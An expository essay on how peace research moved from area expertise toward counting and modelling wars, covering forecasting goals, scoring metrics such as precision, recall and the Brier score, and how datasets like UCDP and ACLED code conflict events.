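# Lessons from the quantitative turn in peace research for AI conflict modeling

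## What conflict research tries to predict and how predictions are scored

Peace research, the academic study of the causes of war and the conditions of peace, took shape as a field in the 1950s. In *Peace research*, Gleditsch, Nordkvelle and Strand (2014) reviewed the first 49 volumes of the *Journal of Peace Research* and found that the field's main concern at the start was negative peace, meaning less war. Positive peace, meaning cooperation or integration, was always on the agenda too. The field has since more or less returned to studying violence, though it now focuses more on civil war than on war between states.

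Most people who studied war used to write histories of particular wars or specialize in one part of the world. In the quantitative turn, which began in the 1930s and took hold above all after 1960, scholars started to count wars and test claims about them with statistics and game theory. In 1973 J. David Singer, who founded the Correlates of War project to collect such counts, called prediction the "number one task" of peace research. Hegre, Metternich and colleagues (2017) quote him in *Being Policy Relevant in Peace Research means Forecasting* and add that the field then had neither the theories nor the data for forecasting and mostly dropped it. Forecasting has since come back. People now also put the same questions to AI advisers, which are language models asked to analyse a conflict, forecast it or recommend action.

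### Area studies and thick description

Area studies is research on one region by people who know its languages, history and politics. *The Politics of Knowledge* (Szanton 2002) describes it as a family of fields that share a commitment to intensive language study, long fieldwork in the local language, close attention to local histories and viewpoints, checking theory against detailed observation, and talking across disciplines.

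Much of what such scholars know takes the form of thick description, which explains what an act means to the people involved as well as describing the outward behaviour. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz, who made the phrase famous, took it and the main example in *Thick Description* (Geertz 1973) from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In the example, two boys contract their right eyelids. One has a twitch. The other is deliberately signalling to a friend in a code they both know, hoping nobody else will notice. A third boy then copies the movement to make fun of the winker, and may have practised in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. The thin description, "rapidly contracting his right eyelids", is true of all three boys.

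In a conflict, the puzzling behavior is more often a crowd's. Shia custom in Iran marks the fortieth day after a death with the *chehellom*, a ceremony where mourners weep in public. On 9 January 1978, security forces killed at least five protesters in the city of Qom. According to Brookings' timeline *The Iranian revolution* (2019), mourners gathered in cities across the country forty days later, on 18 February. A student protester died in Tabriz, riots followed, and the cycle of mourning, protest and repression continued through the spring in three dozen cities. Coders who log incidents by date, place, actors and type would have recorded a series of demonstrations, but someone who knew the custom could have predicted the date of the next one.

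The meaning of a rite can also change. In early 2026, Iranian families again held fortieth-day ceremonies for protesters whom the state had killed. New Lines Magazine's *Dance and Doves at Funerals Are Defying Iran’s Regime* describes crowds dancing and clapping to a pop song, and a sister releasing doves. Nahid Siamdoust, a Middle East scholar interviewed by the magazine, read this as open defiance because the mourners were refusing the religion that the state champions. An outsider might take it for a milder event than a weeping procession.

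The weakness of this sort of interpretation is that somebody has to decide which reading is right. The political scientists Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba wanted to treat "he is winking" as a hypothesis. They proposed recording every contraction of the eyelid, then checking whether the friend is looking and whether he responds. Guild (2019), in *What's in a Wink?*, finds this absurd and points out that one could just ask the boy. He is probably right about a wink, but the hypothesis-testing approach suits the Iranian case better. If the fortieth day matters as much as the regional scholar thinks, protests should cluster at forty-day intervals after killings, and anyone with dated records can check. But nobody could have predicted from the custom alone whether the police would shoot in February.

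### Explaining, forecasting, reading a leader, advising

Someone who wants to "predict war" may want an explanation of past wars, a forecast of where violence will occur, a prediction of what a particular leader will do, or advice on how to respond. People often confuse these four goals.

Explanation looks backward. A researcher starts from a theory, say that falling export prices bring on civil war, and estimates from past data whether the effect is there. It is tempting to suppose that a model which explains well will also forecast well. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, shows why it need not. The expected squared error of a prediction for a new case has three parts:

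expected error = noise + bias² + estimation variance

Some forecast error is noise, which remains even if the model is exactly right. The rest is bias, which comes from having the wrong model, and variance, which comes from estimating the model on a limited sample. Researchers who want to explain conflict try to keep bias low because they need to get the causes right. Forecasters care only about total error, so they will accept a cruder, slightly false model if its estimates vary less from sample to sample. A wrong model can therefore forecast better than the true one. Wars are rare, so samples are small, which makes this problem worse.

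Mueller and Rauh (2021) write in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* that variables economists have identified as causes of conflict typically are not good predictors of it. For example, commodity prices are central to recent economic work on the causes of conflict, but when they weighted the prices of 60 commodities by each country's exports, they did not get a good forecast of outbreaks.

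Forecasting does not require an account of causes. *Introduction* (Hegre, Nygård and colleagues, 2017), the opening article of a journal issue on forecasting, defines it as predicting outcomes that have not happened yet, using a model estimated on past outcomes. A forecast usually gives a probability of conflict, or a number of deaths, for each country or map square in each month.

Predicting whether Vladimir Putin will order a particular attack next month is different from estimating a country's risk, which draws on thousands of roughly comparable country-months. Putin is one person, and he knows that other people are guessing at his intentions. Guild says that someone well versed in Russian history, and in Putin's own experience as an intelligence officer who watched the Soviet Union fall, can make a reasonably informed inference about what he is thinking. That seems fair, but such inferences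 are hard to score because one correct guess about one leader proves very little. Telling skill from luck takes many such guesses with probabilities attached.

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) gives the standard illustration of when a forecast is enough to advise a policymaker. One policymaker faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance. Another sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella. The rain dance is worth the money only if dancing causes rain, while the umbrella decision requires only a forecast. Moving food and tents towards a likely war zone is an umbrella decision. Sending mediators or peacekeepers is closer to the rain dance, because it aims to change what happens, and even an accurate forecast may not show whether it would help. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (2024), which describes a contest among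 conflict-forecasting teams, presents umbrella decisions as the more realistic use of forecasts, because governments and the United Nations may hope to prevent escalation but can more often soften its consequences. Mueller and Rauh argue that prevention requires both an estimate of what an intervention would do and a forecast precise enough to show where to try it.

### Onset and continuation

Onset is the start of a conflict in a place that was at peace, and continuation is the persistence of an existing conflict. The odds of the two are so different that it makes little sense to speak of "predicting conflict" without saying which one is meant.

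Mueller and Rauh measured the difference on monthly data for some 190 countries. They counted an outbreak whenever fighting killed at least one person in a country after a month without such deaths. Just after an episode of violence ends, the monthly chance of a new outbreak is close to 40%. It falls to about 0.5% after two quiet years and about 0.2% after ten. Almost 90% of the outbreaks came within two years of the previous episode, so most onsets under this definition are relapses. Mueller and Rauh use the term "hard problem" only for outbreaks in countries without a recent history of violence, and they test their model on countries that have had ten quiet years.

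Apart from the low rate, prediction is difficult because the best single predictor of violence is recent violence, and a country with ten quiet years has none. In those cases, a model that used only conflict history did about as well as a coin toss. There are also few onsets in such countries to learn from.

Models fitted to minimise error also tend to miss rare onsets of violence. Suppose a district has a 1% chance of a massacre of 100 people next month and a 99% chance of no deaths. A forecast of one death minimises expected squared error and a forecast of zero minimises expected absolute error, so the map shows peace either way. *The geometry of conflict* (2026), which forecasts deaths from the pattern of earlier deaths, acknowledges that when general models of this kind aim to minimise error, the reward for predicting a rare onset is too small to justify the risk of being wrong. It proposes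 judging models on both their error in active zones and a separate, heavily rewarded score for onsets in quiet ones.

### Keeping score

A model can fit past wars well and still fail to predict new ones. Forecasters therefore test models out of sample, on cases they did not use to build them. *Triangulating War* (2018) uses the simplest version of this test, fitting a model of deadly disputes between states to the years 1816–1990 and testing it on 1991–2001. For each month from February 2005 to August 2020, Mueller and Rauh fitted their model to the data from all earlier months and then forecast that month. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* is stricter still because it put the competing models on record before the forecast period began.

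All these designs try to prevent leakage, where information about the answers reaches a model before the test and inflates its score. Leakage can happen by accident. Mueller and Rauh note that the compilers of many economic series recode them over time, so a model meant to use only what was known in 2006 may be using later information.

Suppose 1,000 country-years all begin at peace, and conflict starts in 30 of them. The base rate, which is how often an event happens across all comparable cases, is 3%. A forecaster who always predicts peace is right in 970 cases, which is 97% accuracy, but misses all 30 conflicts. The no-change baseline, which predicts that the next period will look like the last, gives the same answers here because every country starts at peace.

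High accuracy can mean little when the events being predicted are rare. In 1884 Sergeant John Finley issued tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States, and 96.6% of them were correct. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* recounts that a critic replied that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Conflict events can be even rarer. In *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (2014), irregular leadership changes occur in 0.17% of country-months, so a model that never predicted one would be 99.8% accurate.

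Suppose that a model assigns a risk to each of the 1,000 country-years, and an analyst raises an alarm for the 50 with the highest risk. Conflict starts in 18 of those 50.

| | Conflict started | Peace held | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| No alarm | 12 | 938 | 950 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is (18 + 938) / 1,000, or 95.6%, which is lower than for "always peace". Other measures bring out what the model is good for:

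- Precision, the share of alarms that were right, is 18/50 = 36%.
- Recall, the share of real onsets that the alarms caught, is 18/30 = 60%.
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2 × 0.36 × 0.60 / (0.36 + 0.60) = 0.45.

A precision of 36% is twelve times better than chance, since 50 random alarms would have caught one or two onsets, a precision of 3%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the smaller of the two. Raising the alarm everywhere would push recall to 100% but leave precision at 3%, giving an F1 of about 0.06.

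The best cutoff for raising an alarm depends on how much worse it is to miss a war than to raise a false alarm. A lower cutoff catches more onsets, but usually a larger share of the alarms are false. A government that considers a missed war far worse than a wasted mission should accept the extra false alarms, but F1 doesn't reflect that preference because it weighs precision and recall equally. A false alarm can also be right about the underlying risk. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025) reports false alarms in northeastern Nigeria in 2015, when an army offensive had just driven back the jihadist group Boko Haram. Its analysis indicates that the long-term risk there had never waned. A warning that leads someone to prevent a war would also count as a false alarm.

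Many studies also report the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen onset a higher risk than a randomly chosen peaceful case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. AUC can make a model look better than it is when events are rare, because the ROC curve plots recall against the share of peaceful cases that set off an alarm. In the example, that share is only 3.3% (32/970), even though nearly two in three alarms were false. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016) therefore recommends plotting precision against recall for rare events, and *Triangulating War* reports such a curve for the same reason.

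Forecasters who give probabilities deserve a score for the probabilities themselves. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of cases, pᵢ is the forecast probability for case i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. In the example, forecasting 0% for every country-year gives a score of 0.0300, and forecasting the base rate of 3% gives 0.0291. Both scores are close to zero because onsets are rare, so it is more useful to compare a forecast's score with the base rate's score than with zero.

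If the model gives 36% to each of the 50 cases with an alarm and 1.3% to each of the rest, it is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often conflict actually started in each group. Its Brier score is 0.0234, about a fifth better than the score from giving every case the base rate. If the model instead gives 90% to each of the 50, the alarms stay the same, and so do precision, recall and F1. But the Brier score rises to 0.0379, which is worse than the score from giving every case 0%. An official who acted on the 90% would have been misled, because conflict started in only 36% of those cases. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that gives every country 3% is perfectly calibrated but does not separate dangerous countries from safe ones.

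Scores also depend heavily on which cases are included. If 150 country-years in which a war was already under way are added, and the war continues in 135 of them, the no-change baseline has a precision of 90% (135 of 150), a recall of 82% (135 of 165) and an F1 of 0.86, although it still predicts none of the onsets.

Evidence on how well anyone does these things comes in several kinds. Statistical studies of past wars can help explain why wars happen, but they are evidence about forecasting only if someone has tested them out of sample. Live forecasting systems show whether it is possible to predict where violence will occur, but seldom show why it occurs. Game-theoretic models offer reasons why two sides would fight when a bargain would leave both better off. Few of these models produce a date or a probability, so researchers test them by checking whether the mechanism appears in real cases.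 Regional experts are well placed to judge what an act means locally or what a leader wants, but they often don't give probabilities, so their accuracy is hard to measure. Researchers have tested language models with both forecasting questions and simulated crises. They can compute a Brier score for a forecast once the outcome is known, but a simulated crisis has no true outcome, so people must judge the model's recommendation on other grounds.

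## How counting and modelling gained ground on regional expertise

Counting and modelling entered the study of conflict through two separate disputes. In one, scholars who counted wars challenged diplomatic historians and the classical theorists of international relations. The other began later in comparative politics, the branch of political science that compares how countries govern themselves. There, rational-choice theorists, who explain politics by assuming that people choose whatever best serves their goals, challenged area specialists. The disputes converged around 2000. By then conflict researchers had turned to civil wars, many of them in countries that area specialists knew best.

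### Counting wars

At first only a few individuals did the counting. The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin published a statistical survey of wars in 1937. Quincy Wright, of the University of Chicago, followed with *A Study of War* in 1942. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who also wrote equations for arms races, compiled figures on "deadly quarrels" that came out as a book in 1960. In *Patterns in International Warfare, 1816-1965*, Small and Singer see the work that Wright and Richardson began in the 1930s as the turning point in the effort to understand war. They thought most earlier studies either argued from anecdotes about a few famous wars or lumped together every kind of violence.

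Peace research gained institutions in the 1950s. *Genealogy of Behaviourist Peace Research* (Sousa, 2017) recounts that Kenneth Boulding and colleagues at the University of Michigan founded the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1957 and a research centre two years later. Johan Galtung helped found the Peace Research Institute Oslo in 1959. The Americans avoided the word "peace" partly because many people at the time thought peace movements served Soviet interests.

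The peace researchers disagreed with historians about method and with Cold War strategists about purpose. Strategic studies, the field that advised governments on the use of force, already relied on game theory and mathematics, so quantitative methods did not distinguish peace research from it. In Sousa's account, the strategists asked how to win a war, or at least not lose it, while the peace researchers asked what causes wars.

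J. David Singer's early career shows how unwelcome that second question could be. Singer, a former naval officer, had taken up statistics on the advice of the psychologist Otto Klineberg. According to the alumni magazine Michigan Today, the chair of political science at Michigan repeatedly told him to decide whether he was a political scientist or a peace researcher, and Singer said he was both. After two years the university let his contract lapse, and rehired him only when the department had a new chair and opposition to the Vietnam War was growing.

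According to the Correlates of War Project's *History*, Singer founded the project in 1963. His main partner, Melvin Small, was a historian, so the two camps were never fully separate. They first had to define "state" and "war". The definition of war they published in *The Wages of War* (1972) has guided hundreds of scholars since.

With a list of 93 wars from 1816 to 1965, Small and Singer could check claims that historians had only asserted, such as those about traditional enemies. Of the 209 pairs of states that fought each other in the 50 wars between states, only 19% had fought before, while 21% had been allies in an earlier war. Richardson, who used a broader list of wars and counted slightly differently, had found that 48% of opposing pairs fought more than once.

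Despite the 19% figure, a past war between two states could still have raised the chance of another far above the base rate. More than half of the states in the data (77 of 144) never fought an international war, so most pairs of states had no history of war. Testing whether traditional enemies were more likely to fight would require looking at the pairs that stayed at peace as well.

### Bull's judgment and Singer's evidence

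By the 1960s the two camps were known as behaviouralists and traditionalists. The behaviouralists wanted to use methods from the natural sciences to explain the observed behaviour of states. The traditionalists worked from history, law and political philosophy, and saw no need to validate every theory with data.

Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist working in Britain, defended the traditionalist side in a 1966 article subtitled "The Case for a Classical Approach". He argued for theorising that openly relies on judgment. His main objection to the behaviouralists was that if scholars accepted only what they could strictly verify, they would have very little of importance to say about international relations. Scholars cannot use a dataset to determine whether states form a society, or when one state may rightly intervene in another. Morton Kaplan published a defence of the scientific approach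 the same year. Singer replied to Bull in 1969 under the subtitle "Insight Without Evidence", which summarised his complaint.

Singer made the case again in *The Behavioral Approach to Diplomatic History*, an essay for a less friendly audience of diplomatic historians. The diplomat George Kennan had testified that nobody making a far-reaching foreign policy decision can know precisely what will follow. Singer grants that this is partly true but suspects that the uncertainty may come from how people study diplomacy. He also grants that researchers need intuition to form hypotheses to test. But he wants knowledge that others can reproduce, because intuitive knowledge is contestable and does not last.

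To generalise about American alliances, Singer would first write rules, with examples, for distinguishing defence pacts, neutrality pacts and ententes. Someone who knew little about the subject could then read the treaties and sort them. This threatened historians because much of the skill they had relied on was now in written rules that outsiders could inspect.

Singer still kept some work for experts. A panel of historians might rank countries by power, and a researcher could then see how well a crude index such as military spending matched their ranking. He expected a correlation of about 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But if a panel rated economic boycotts as more provocative than ultimatums, and confrontations with ultimatums then turned out to end often in war while those with boycotts seldom did, Singer would have been inclined to doubt the panel's scale.

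On the question of evidence, Singer seems to have had the better argument, because nobody can check an unrecorded judgment, even a wise one. But Bull's worry about what the method could deliver was fair. Small and Singer reported patterns from their 93 wars, yet they still described the causes of war as an old problem that further use of the data should help to solve.

In the late 1960s the behaviouralists faced a second attack, from fellow peace researchers. Marxist-influenced activists found a neutral tone about war unacceptable, and Galtung widened the idea of violence to include "structural violence", meaning harm caused by an unjust social system rather than by anyone's act. Sousa traces the break to two conferences about the Vietnam War, in 1968 and 1969. Afterwards the two groups had little to do with each other. The quantitative scholars stayed with the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*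 and Oslo's *Journal of Peace Research*, while the activists gathered around other journals. The broad idea of peace was popular for about a decade and then, as Gleditsch and colleagues put it, largely evaporated. The leading journals became more quantitative partly because people who disliked the approach had gone elsewhere.

### Rational choice against area studies

Area specialists owed more to the Cold War than Singer's circle did. From 1958, under Title VI of the National Defense Education Act, the US government paid universities to teach foreign languages and run area centres. Ahram (2011), in *The theory and method of comparative area studies*, notes that the standard division of the world into five or six regions developed alongside American power and sometimes makes little sense. The countries of Southeast Asia, for example, seem to have little in common except Japanese occupation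 in the Second World War.

The centres also gave specialists independence by providing separate money for seminars, fellowships and travel, so a professor of African politics had little reason to defer to the head of a political science department. Robert Bates, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on Africa, wrote in *Area Studies and the Discipline* (1997) that government deficits and the end of the Cold War reduced funding for area training, and that private foundations also cut their funding instead of making up the difference. Department chairs could then judge specialists by what they contributed to political science in general. Older field researchers gave way to "young technicians", and mid-career scholars, who had trained as area specialists but now had to meet the new standard, suffered most.

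Other critics of area studies went further than Bates. Thomas Pepinsky, in *Comparative Politics Needs Area Studies, and Area Studies Needs Comparative Politics*, recalls that in 1996 the methodologist Gary King wrote that scientists should try to demonstrate "that context makes no difference whatsoever". King meant that if Iraq and Peru behave differently, scholars should look for the measurable condition that accounts for the difference, and once they have found it, knowing which country is which should explain nothing more. This is a reasonable research programme, but it leaves area specialists with the odd task, as Pepinsky describes it, of showing that their own specialised knowledge is irrelevant.

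Chalmers Johnson, a specialist on Japan, defended area studies in the 1997 symposium to which Bates also contributed. He thought that rational-choice theorists started from preconceptions instead of observation. In a 1982 book, Johnson had argued that career officials in the trade ministry steered Japan's postwar growth. Rational-choice scholars replied that elected politicians were in charge, because officials knew that the ruling party would overrule them if they strayed. On that theory politicians seldom need to step in, so a legislature that rarely intervenes fits both accounts. Telling them apart requires finding out what the officials expected and what happened to those who misjudged the party. Area specialists learn such things by reading Japanese and talking to officials.

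Bates didn't really disagree. He asks what an observer should make of a faction leader who withholds patronage from an ally. This may be the first breach of an agreement, in which case the alliance is breaking up, or punishment for an earlier breach, which could lead to a reconciliation. Game theory can explain both cases, but the act is the same in each, so only someone who knows the history can tell which it is. Bates compares this to Geertz's example of the wink and the twitch. He wanted graduate students to learn languages as well as formal theory and statistics, though he admitted that few could master all three before they came up for tenure.

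In 2000 someone using the name "Mr. Perestroika" sent an email, later famous among political scientists, complaining that formal and quantitative methods had come to dominate the profession and that the general journals were biased against work on international relations because so much of it was qualitative. Maliniak, Oakes and colleagues (2011), in *International Relations in the US Academy*, tested the complaint on 2,806 articles published in 12 leading journals between 1980 and 2007. They found that it was right about quantitative methods but not about formal models. In the general political science journals, 83% of the articles on international relations in 1993 were quantitative. Formal models appeared in only 13% of articles over the whole period, and their share in the security journals had fallen to its lowest point, 7%, at about the time of the protest.

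The protest may have done some good. From 2002, the *American Political Science Review*, the profession's main journal, published a wider mix of work on international relations than any other journal in the sample. Of its articles in that field, 39% used statistics, 32% used formal theory and 25% included qualitative analysis (one article can use several methods).

### The disputes meet over civil war

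The Correlates of War project published its first data on wars within states in 1982. The number of such conflicts peaked in 1991, after the Cold War, and economists and political scientists of many kinds began studying why they start. Sousa describes two camps, one holding that civil wars break out where rebellion is militarily and financially feasible, and the other that they break out where groups have grievances.

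A much-cited 2003 article by James Fearon and David Laitin shows how far counting and modelling had mixed with regional expertise. Fearon was a game theorist, and Laitin had done fieldwork in Somalia and Nigeria. They tested explanations of civil war on a dataset that covered most of the world.

In such a dataset a country is usually one row of numbers per year. Ahram points out that Sudan belongs at the same time to Africa, the Middle East, the Muslim world and the economic periphery, and a specialist might spend a career on how these overlap. In a global regression they mostly vanish unless the researcher adds something to represent them. Ahram shows how one might do this with an example about food:

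Y = α + β₁ GDP + β₂ MENA + β₃ (MENA × GDP) + u

Y is the share of a country's people who are malnourished, GDP is the logarithm of income per person, and u is the error. MENA is 1 for countries in the Middle East and North Africa and 0 for the rest. The coefficient β₂ measures how much malnutrition in that region differs from malnutrition elsewhere at the same income, and β₃ measures how much the relationship between income and malnutrition differs there. Ahram fits this model to figures from 1980 and finds that countries in the region had less malnutrition than comparable countries, and that their malnutrition depended less on income.

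The equation shows that the region is different but not why. Area specialists already had an explanation: governments there had guaranteed peasants and workers food and a safety net in exchange for political quiet. That explanation might matter a good deal to someone trying to predict what will happen when such a government cuts the bread subsidy.

Researchers often left region out of their models altogether. Ahram looked at 741 articles that seven journals published between 2003 and 2005. Of these, 82 ran regressions across several regions, but only 22 of the 82 included any marker for region, and two let the effect of another variable differ by region. In the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 28% of articles (32 of 115) ran cross-regional regressions, compared with 8% in the other six journals together, and only eight of the 32 included a regional marker. Ahram chose that journal because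 it specialises in quantitative work, so it is an extreme case, but it is also one of the two main journals in the study of conflict.

### Why the shift happened

Quantitative peace researchers seem to have begun the quantitative turn because they believed in it. Money doesn't explain it, because in the 1950s and 1960s the US government was paying for area centres, while quantitative researchers like Singer had trouble keeping their jobs. They wanted to show the people who ran the Cold War how countries get into wars, using evidence that couldn't be dismissed. Michigan Today describes Singer as assuming that if he could prove how to avoid war, people in power would surely pay attention.

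Cheap computing helped quantitative research spread. Singer pointed out that a researcher can work out a correlation with pencil and paper, but a computer does it almost instantly and for any number of variables. The Michigan project was still using punched cards in the 1960s. As computing got cheaper, adding another fifty countries to a study became easier, while learning Arabic or Amharic took as long as ever. Bates noticed the effect on graduate students with limited time and money. Many who had to choose between a course in African history and one in econometrics took econometrics.

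Reproducible results also suit an academic career. Even researchers who disagree with a dataset's makers can use it, and they cite it when they do. According to the Journal of Peace Research's *About the journal* page, four of its ten most influential articles by citations present datasets. Since 1998 the journal has required authors to post the data behind their articles so that others can repeat the analysis. An ethnographer has nothing comparable to post, because a reader can't repeat two years of conversations in a village. The Correlates of War project also trained many people who later became prominent in international relations, and they presumably taught their own students to work the same way.

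Hiring and publishing then reinforced each other. In a 2008 survey by Maliniak and colleagues, half of the American international relations scholars under 30 gave statistics as their main method, compared with 8% of those over 65. Some of the gap may come from selection, since fieldwork is slow and anyone with an academic post before 30 must have trained quickly. Still, a department that hires on publications in leading journals will tend to hire scholars who do the kind of work those journals publish.

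### Did counting displace regional knowledge?

How much ground quantitative methods gained on regional expertise depends on whether one counts articles or people. It also depends on the field, because comparative politics looks quite different from international relations.

| What was counted | Qualitative | Quantitative |
|---|---|---|
| International relations articles in 12 journals, 2006 (Maliniak and colleagues) | 29% | 53% |
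| US international relations scholars by main method, 2008 (Maliniak and colleagues) | 68% | 23% |
| Comparative politics articles in three journals, 1989–2004 (Munck and Snyder) | 63% | 37% |

Qualitative work led in international relations journals in almost every year from 1983 until 2002, when statistical work overtook it. At *International Studies Quarterly*, the quantitative share of articles rose from 14% in 1989 to 67% in 2006. Scholars themselves had changed much less, since about three times as many American scholars called their work mainly qualitative as mainly quantitative.

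Maliniak and colleagues suspect that the journals are biased against qualitative work. Another possible explanation for the gap is that qualitative scholars often write books, which are far less quantitative than articles, and statisticians may publish more articles each. *Is International Relations a Global Discipline?* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2018) reports a later survey, conducted in 2014, of 5,139 scholars in 32 countries. Of these scholars, 60% worked mainly with qualitative methods, and statistics was not the leading method in any country, including the United States. About 19% said they used thick description.

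Regional specialists kept a much larger place in comparative politics. *Debating the Direction of Comparative Politics* (Munck and Snyder 2007) examined 319 articles from the three leading American journals in that field. About 70% dealt with a single region. Formal deductive theory, which had caused alarm in the 1990s, appeared in only 4.4% of the articles that proposed a theory. But the journals covered the world unevenly, with Western Europe figuring in 41% of articles and South Asia in 5.9%. Only 3.8% of articles dealt with civil wars and violence, so the journals would not have offered much regional knowledge of a war in South Asia.

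An article about one region need not be qualitative, so these figures combine two kinds of loss. A scholar may give up regional knowledge for global datasets, or may keep the region and study it with statistics. The second seems more common in recent comparative politics. For "The Return of the Single Country Study", Pepinsky (2018) coded articles from six journals at five-year intervals from 1965 to 2015, and in 2017. *Comparative Politics and the New Area Studies* (2025), which he wrote with Jordan Gans-Morse and Daniel Gingerich, draws on about 4,500 articles and a survey of political scientists, and finds a shift from cross-national datasets to studies of particular countries and regions.

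One reason is probably a change in what quantitative scholars accept as proof of a cause. Torreblanca, Dinneen and colleagues (2026), in *The Credibility Revolution in Political Science*, used language models to classify 91,632 articles from 2003 to 2023. Among quantitative studies that try to explain something, the share that were "design-based" rose from 15% to 40% over that period. These studies rely on situations where chance or an arbitrary rule decided who was exposed to the supposed cause, as in an experiment or a policy that applies only above some threshold. The share that depend mainly on modelling assumptions, as the usual global regression does, fell from 57% to 39%. An arbitrary rule usually applies in only one country, and a researcher has to know that country fairly well to notice it.

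This only partly restored the standing of area specialists. Survey experiments accounted for 44% of the design-based articles in 2023. In these, researchers typically vary the information that respondents read and look for a change in their answers, which takes less local knowledge than studying how a rebel group recruits. Torreblanca and colleagues also report a common criticism of design-based research, that scholars who insist on a clearly identified cause may avoid large historical processes such as state formation. Civil war is presumably hard for them to study too, since wars are not randomly assigned to countries.

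Pepinsky is cautiously positive about the place of area studies in comparative politics. In *Area Studies and Comparative Politics*, written as Russia invaded Ukraine, he argues that the field looks much as it would if area studies had won, although the older generation told him when he was a graduate student that the mainstream had beaten it. Scholars of comparative politics are eager for country-specific knowledge, and they use it in public, for example to explain the invasion to newspaper readers. He adds that quantitative research has pushed out qualitative research, that much is lost as a result, and that some single-country work is "technically sophisticated but substantively vacuous".

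Counting and modelling seem to have gained ground on regional expertise in comparative politics, but in the conflict journals it is fairer to say they displaced it. A specialist could still write about Sudan in 2005, but the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* was more likely to publish a regression that included Sudan in its dataset.

### The money for area centres

Political science departments rarely teach Burmese or Amharic and rely on area centres to do so. In the United States, many of those centres depend on federal money. Cornell's Southeast Asia Program, which Pepinsky has directed, is a National Resource Center under Title VI, the programme the federal government began in 1958.

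In 2025, Pepinsky wrote that the US administration had "set out to dismantle area studies expertise". He said the field also faced major cuts in Europe, Australia and Japan, and challenged readers to name an advanced industrial democracy where it did not. The only country he named as expanding funding for the field was China.

Cuts like these also hurt quantitative scholars, because many of them now study one country at a time. Pepinsky and his co-authors warn that comparative politics as now practised depends on strong area studies institutions. They want departments to credit scholars for building these institutions as much as for serving political science. They also want quantitative researchers to treat country experts, including scholars from the region, as full co-authors rather than as assistants who collect data.

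## What conflict datasets record and what they miss

Every conflict dataset has a rule about what to leave out. The Correlates of War Project defines a war as sustained combat between organised armed forces that causes at least 1,000 battle-related deaths. It later specified that these deaths must occur within twelve months. The conflict in Northern Ireland killed about 3,500 people over three decades but never 1,000 in one year, so it does not count as a war under this rule.

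The Correlates of War Project sorts wars by who fought them, so it needs a list of states. Its *State System Membership (v2024)* (2025) includes a country that belonged to the League of Nations or belongs to the United Nations, or that has at least 500,000 people and diplomatic missions from two major powers. Few kingdoms outside Europe met the criteria for the nineteenth century. The Zulu kingdom did not, so the project lists Britain's 1879 invasion of it separately from wars between states.

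The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, uses a much lower threshold of 25 battle-related deaths in a calendar year, which Northern Ireland passed in its worst years. At least one side must be a government, and the two sides must state incompatible positions about who governs or who controls a territory. UCDP uses the same 25-death threshold for its separate lists of fighting between non-state groups and "one-sided violence" against civilians.

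Even a lower threshold produces odd results, because UCDP counts deaths separately for each pair of opponents. It records no conflict in a country where two rebel groups each fight the government and each fight kills 20 people, but it does record one in a country where a single group's fight with the government kills 25. A model trained on such data would treat the first country as peaceful, although more people died there.

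### From a news report to a row

Researchers used to work mainly with datasets that had one row per country per year. These could show that Uganda had a civil war in 1997, but not that most of the fighting was in the north. *Introducing ACLED* (Raleigh and Hegre, 2005) built on data from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) to code individual battles and their locations in eight countries of West and Central Africa. ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data), now a non-profit organisation, covers the whole world and also records protests, riots and troop movements. UCDP's own event dataset covers 1989 to 2025 and includes an incident only if at least one person died.

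UCDP's staff code these events by hand. Every month they search news agencies for words such as "killed", "wounded" and "massacre", then use local media, NGO reports and social media to clear up doubtful cases. The *UCDP Georeferenced Event Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh 2026) sets out how they turn vague wording into numbers, for example when a news agency reports that dozens of people died last week in fighting between the army and a named rebel group near Kitgum, a town in Uganda.

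| In the report | In the dataset |
|---|---|
| The army and the rebel group | Side A: Government of Uganda; side B: the group |
| "Dozens" | 24 deaths |
| "Near Kitgum" | Kitgum's coordinates, with a code for "within 25 km" |
| "Last week" | Monday to Sunday of the previous week, with a code for "only the week is known" |

Under the same rules, UCDP counts "many" as 3 deaths and "numerous" as 2, deliberately keeping these figures low. Anyone who uses the coordinates but ignores the precision code will place the battle in the middle of the town.

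The dataset can also mislead forecasters. It includes clashes from years below the 25-death threshold, but only if the same two sides crossed the threshold in some other year. The Ugandan government and a rebel group called UNRF II crossed it only in 1997, so their 1996 clashes are in the data because a bigger conflict followed. A model trained on the finished dataset would therefore overrate small clashes as a sign of war, which is a form of leakage.

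### Coding by machine

GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) and ICEWS (the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, developed for the US military) use software to code events. In the classic design, a program searches each sentence for names and verbs from its dictionaries and records who did what to whom. POLECAT, the successor to ICEWS, uses machine learning and a newer set of event categories called PLOVER.

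*When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates PLOVER with an Algerian activist's hunger strike against abuses by the security forces. Announcing the strike should be coded as "threaten", carrying it out as "protest", and ending it after negotiations as "yield", which counts as cooperation. The row does not show whether he stopped because he had won something or because he was exhausted.

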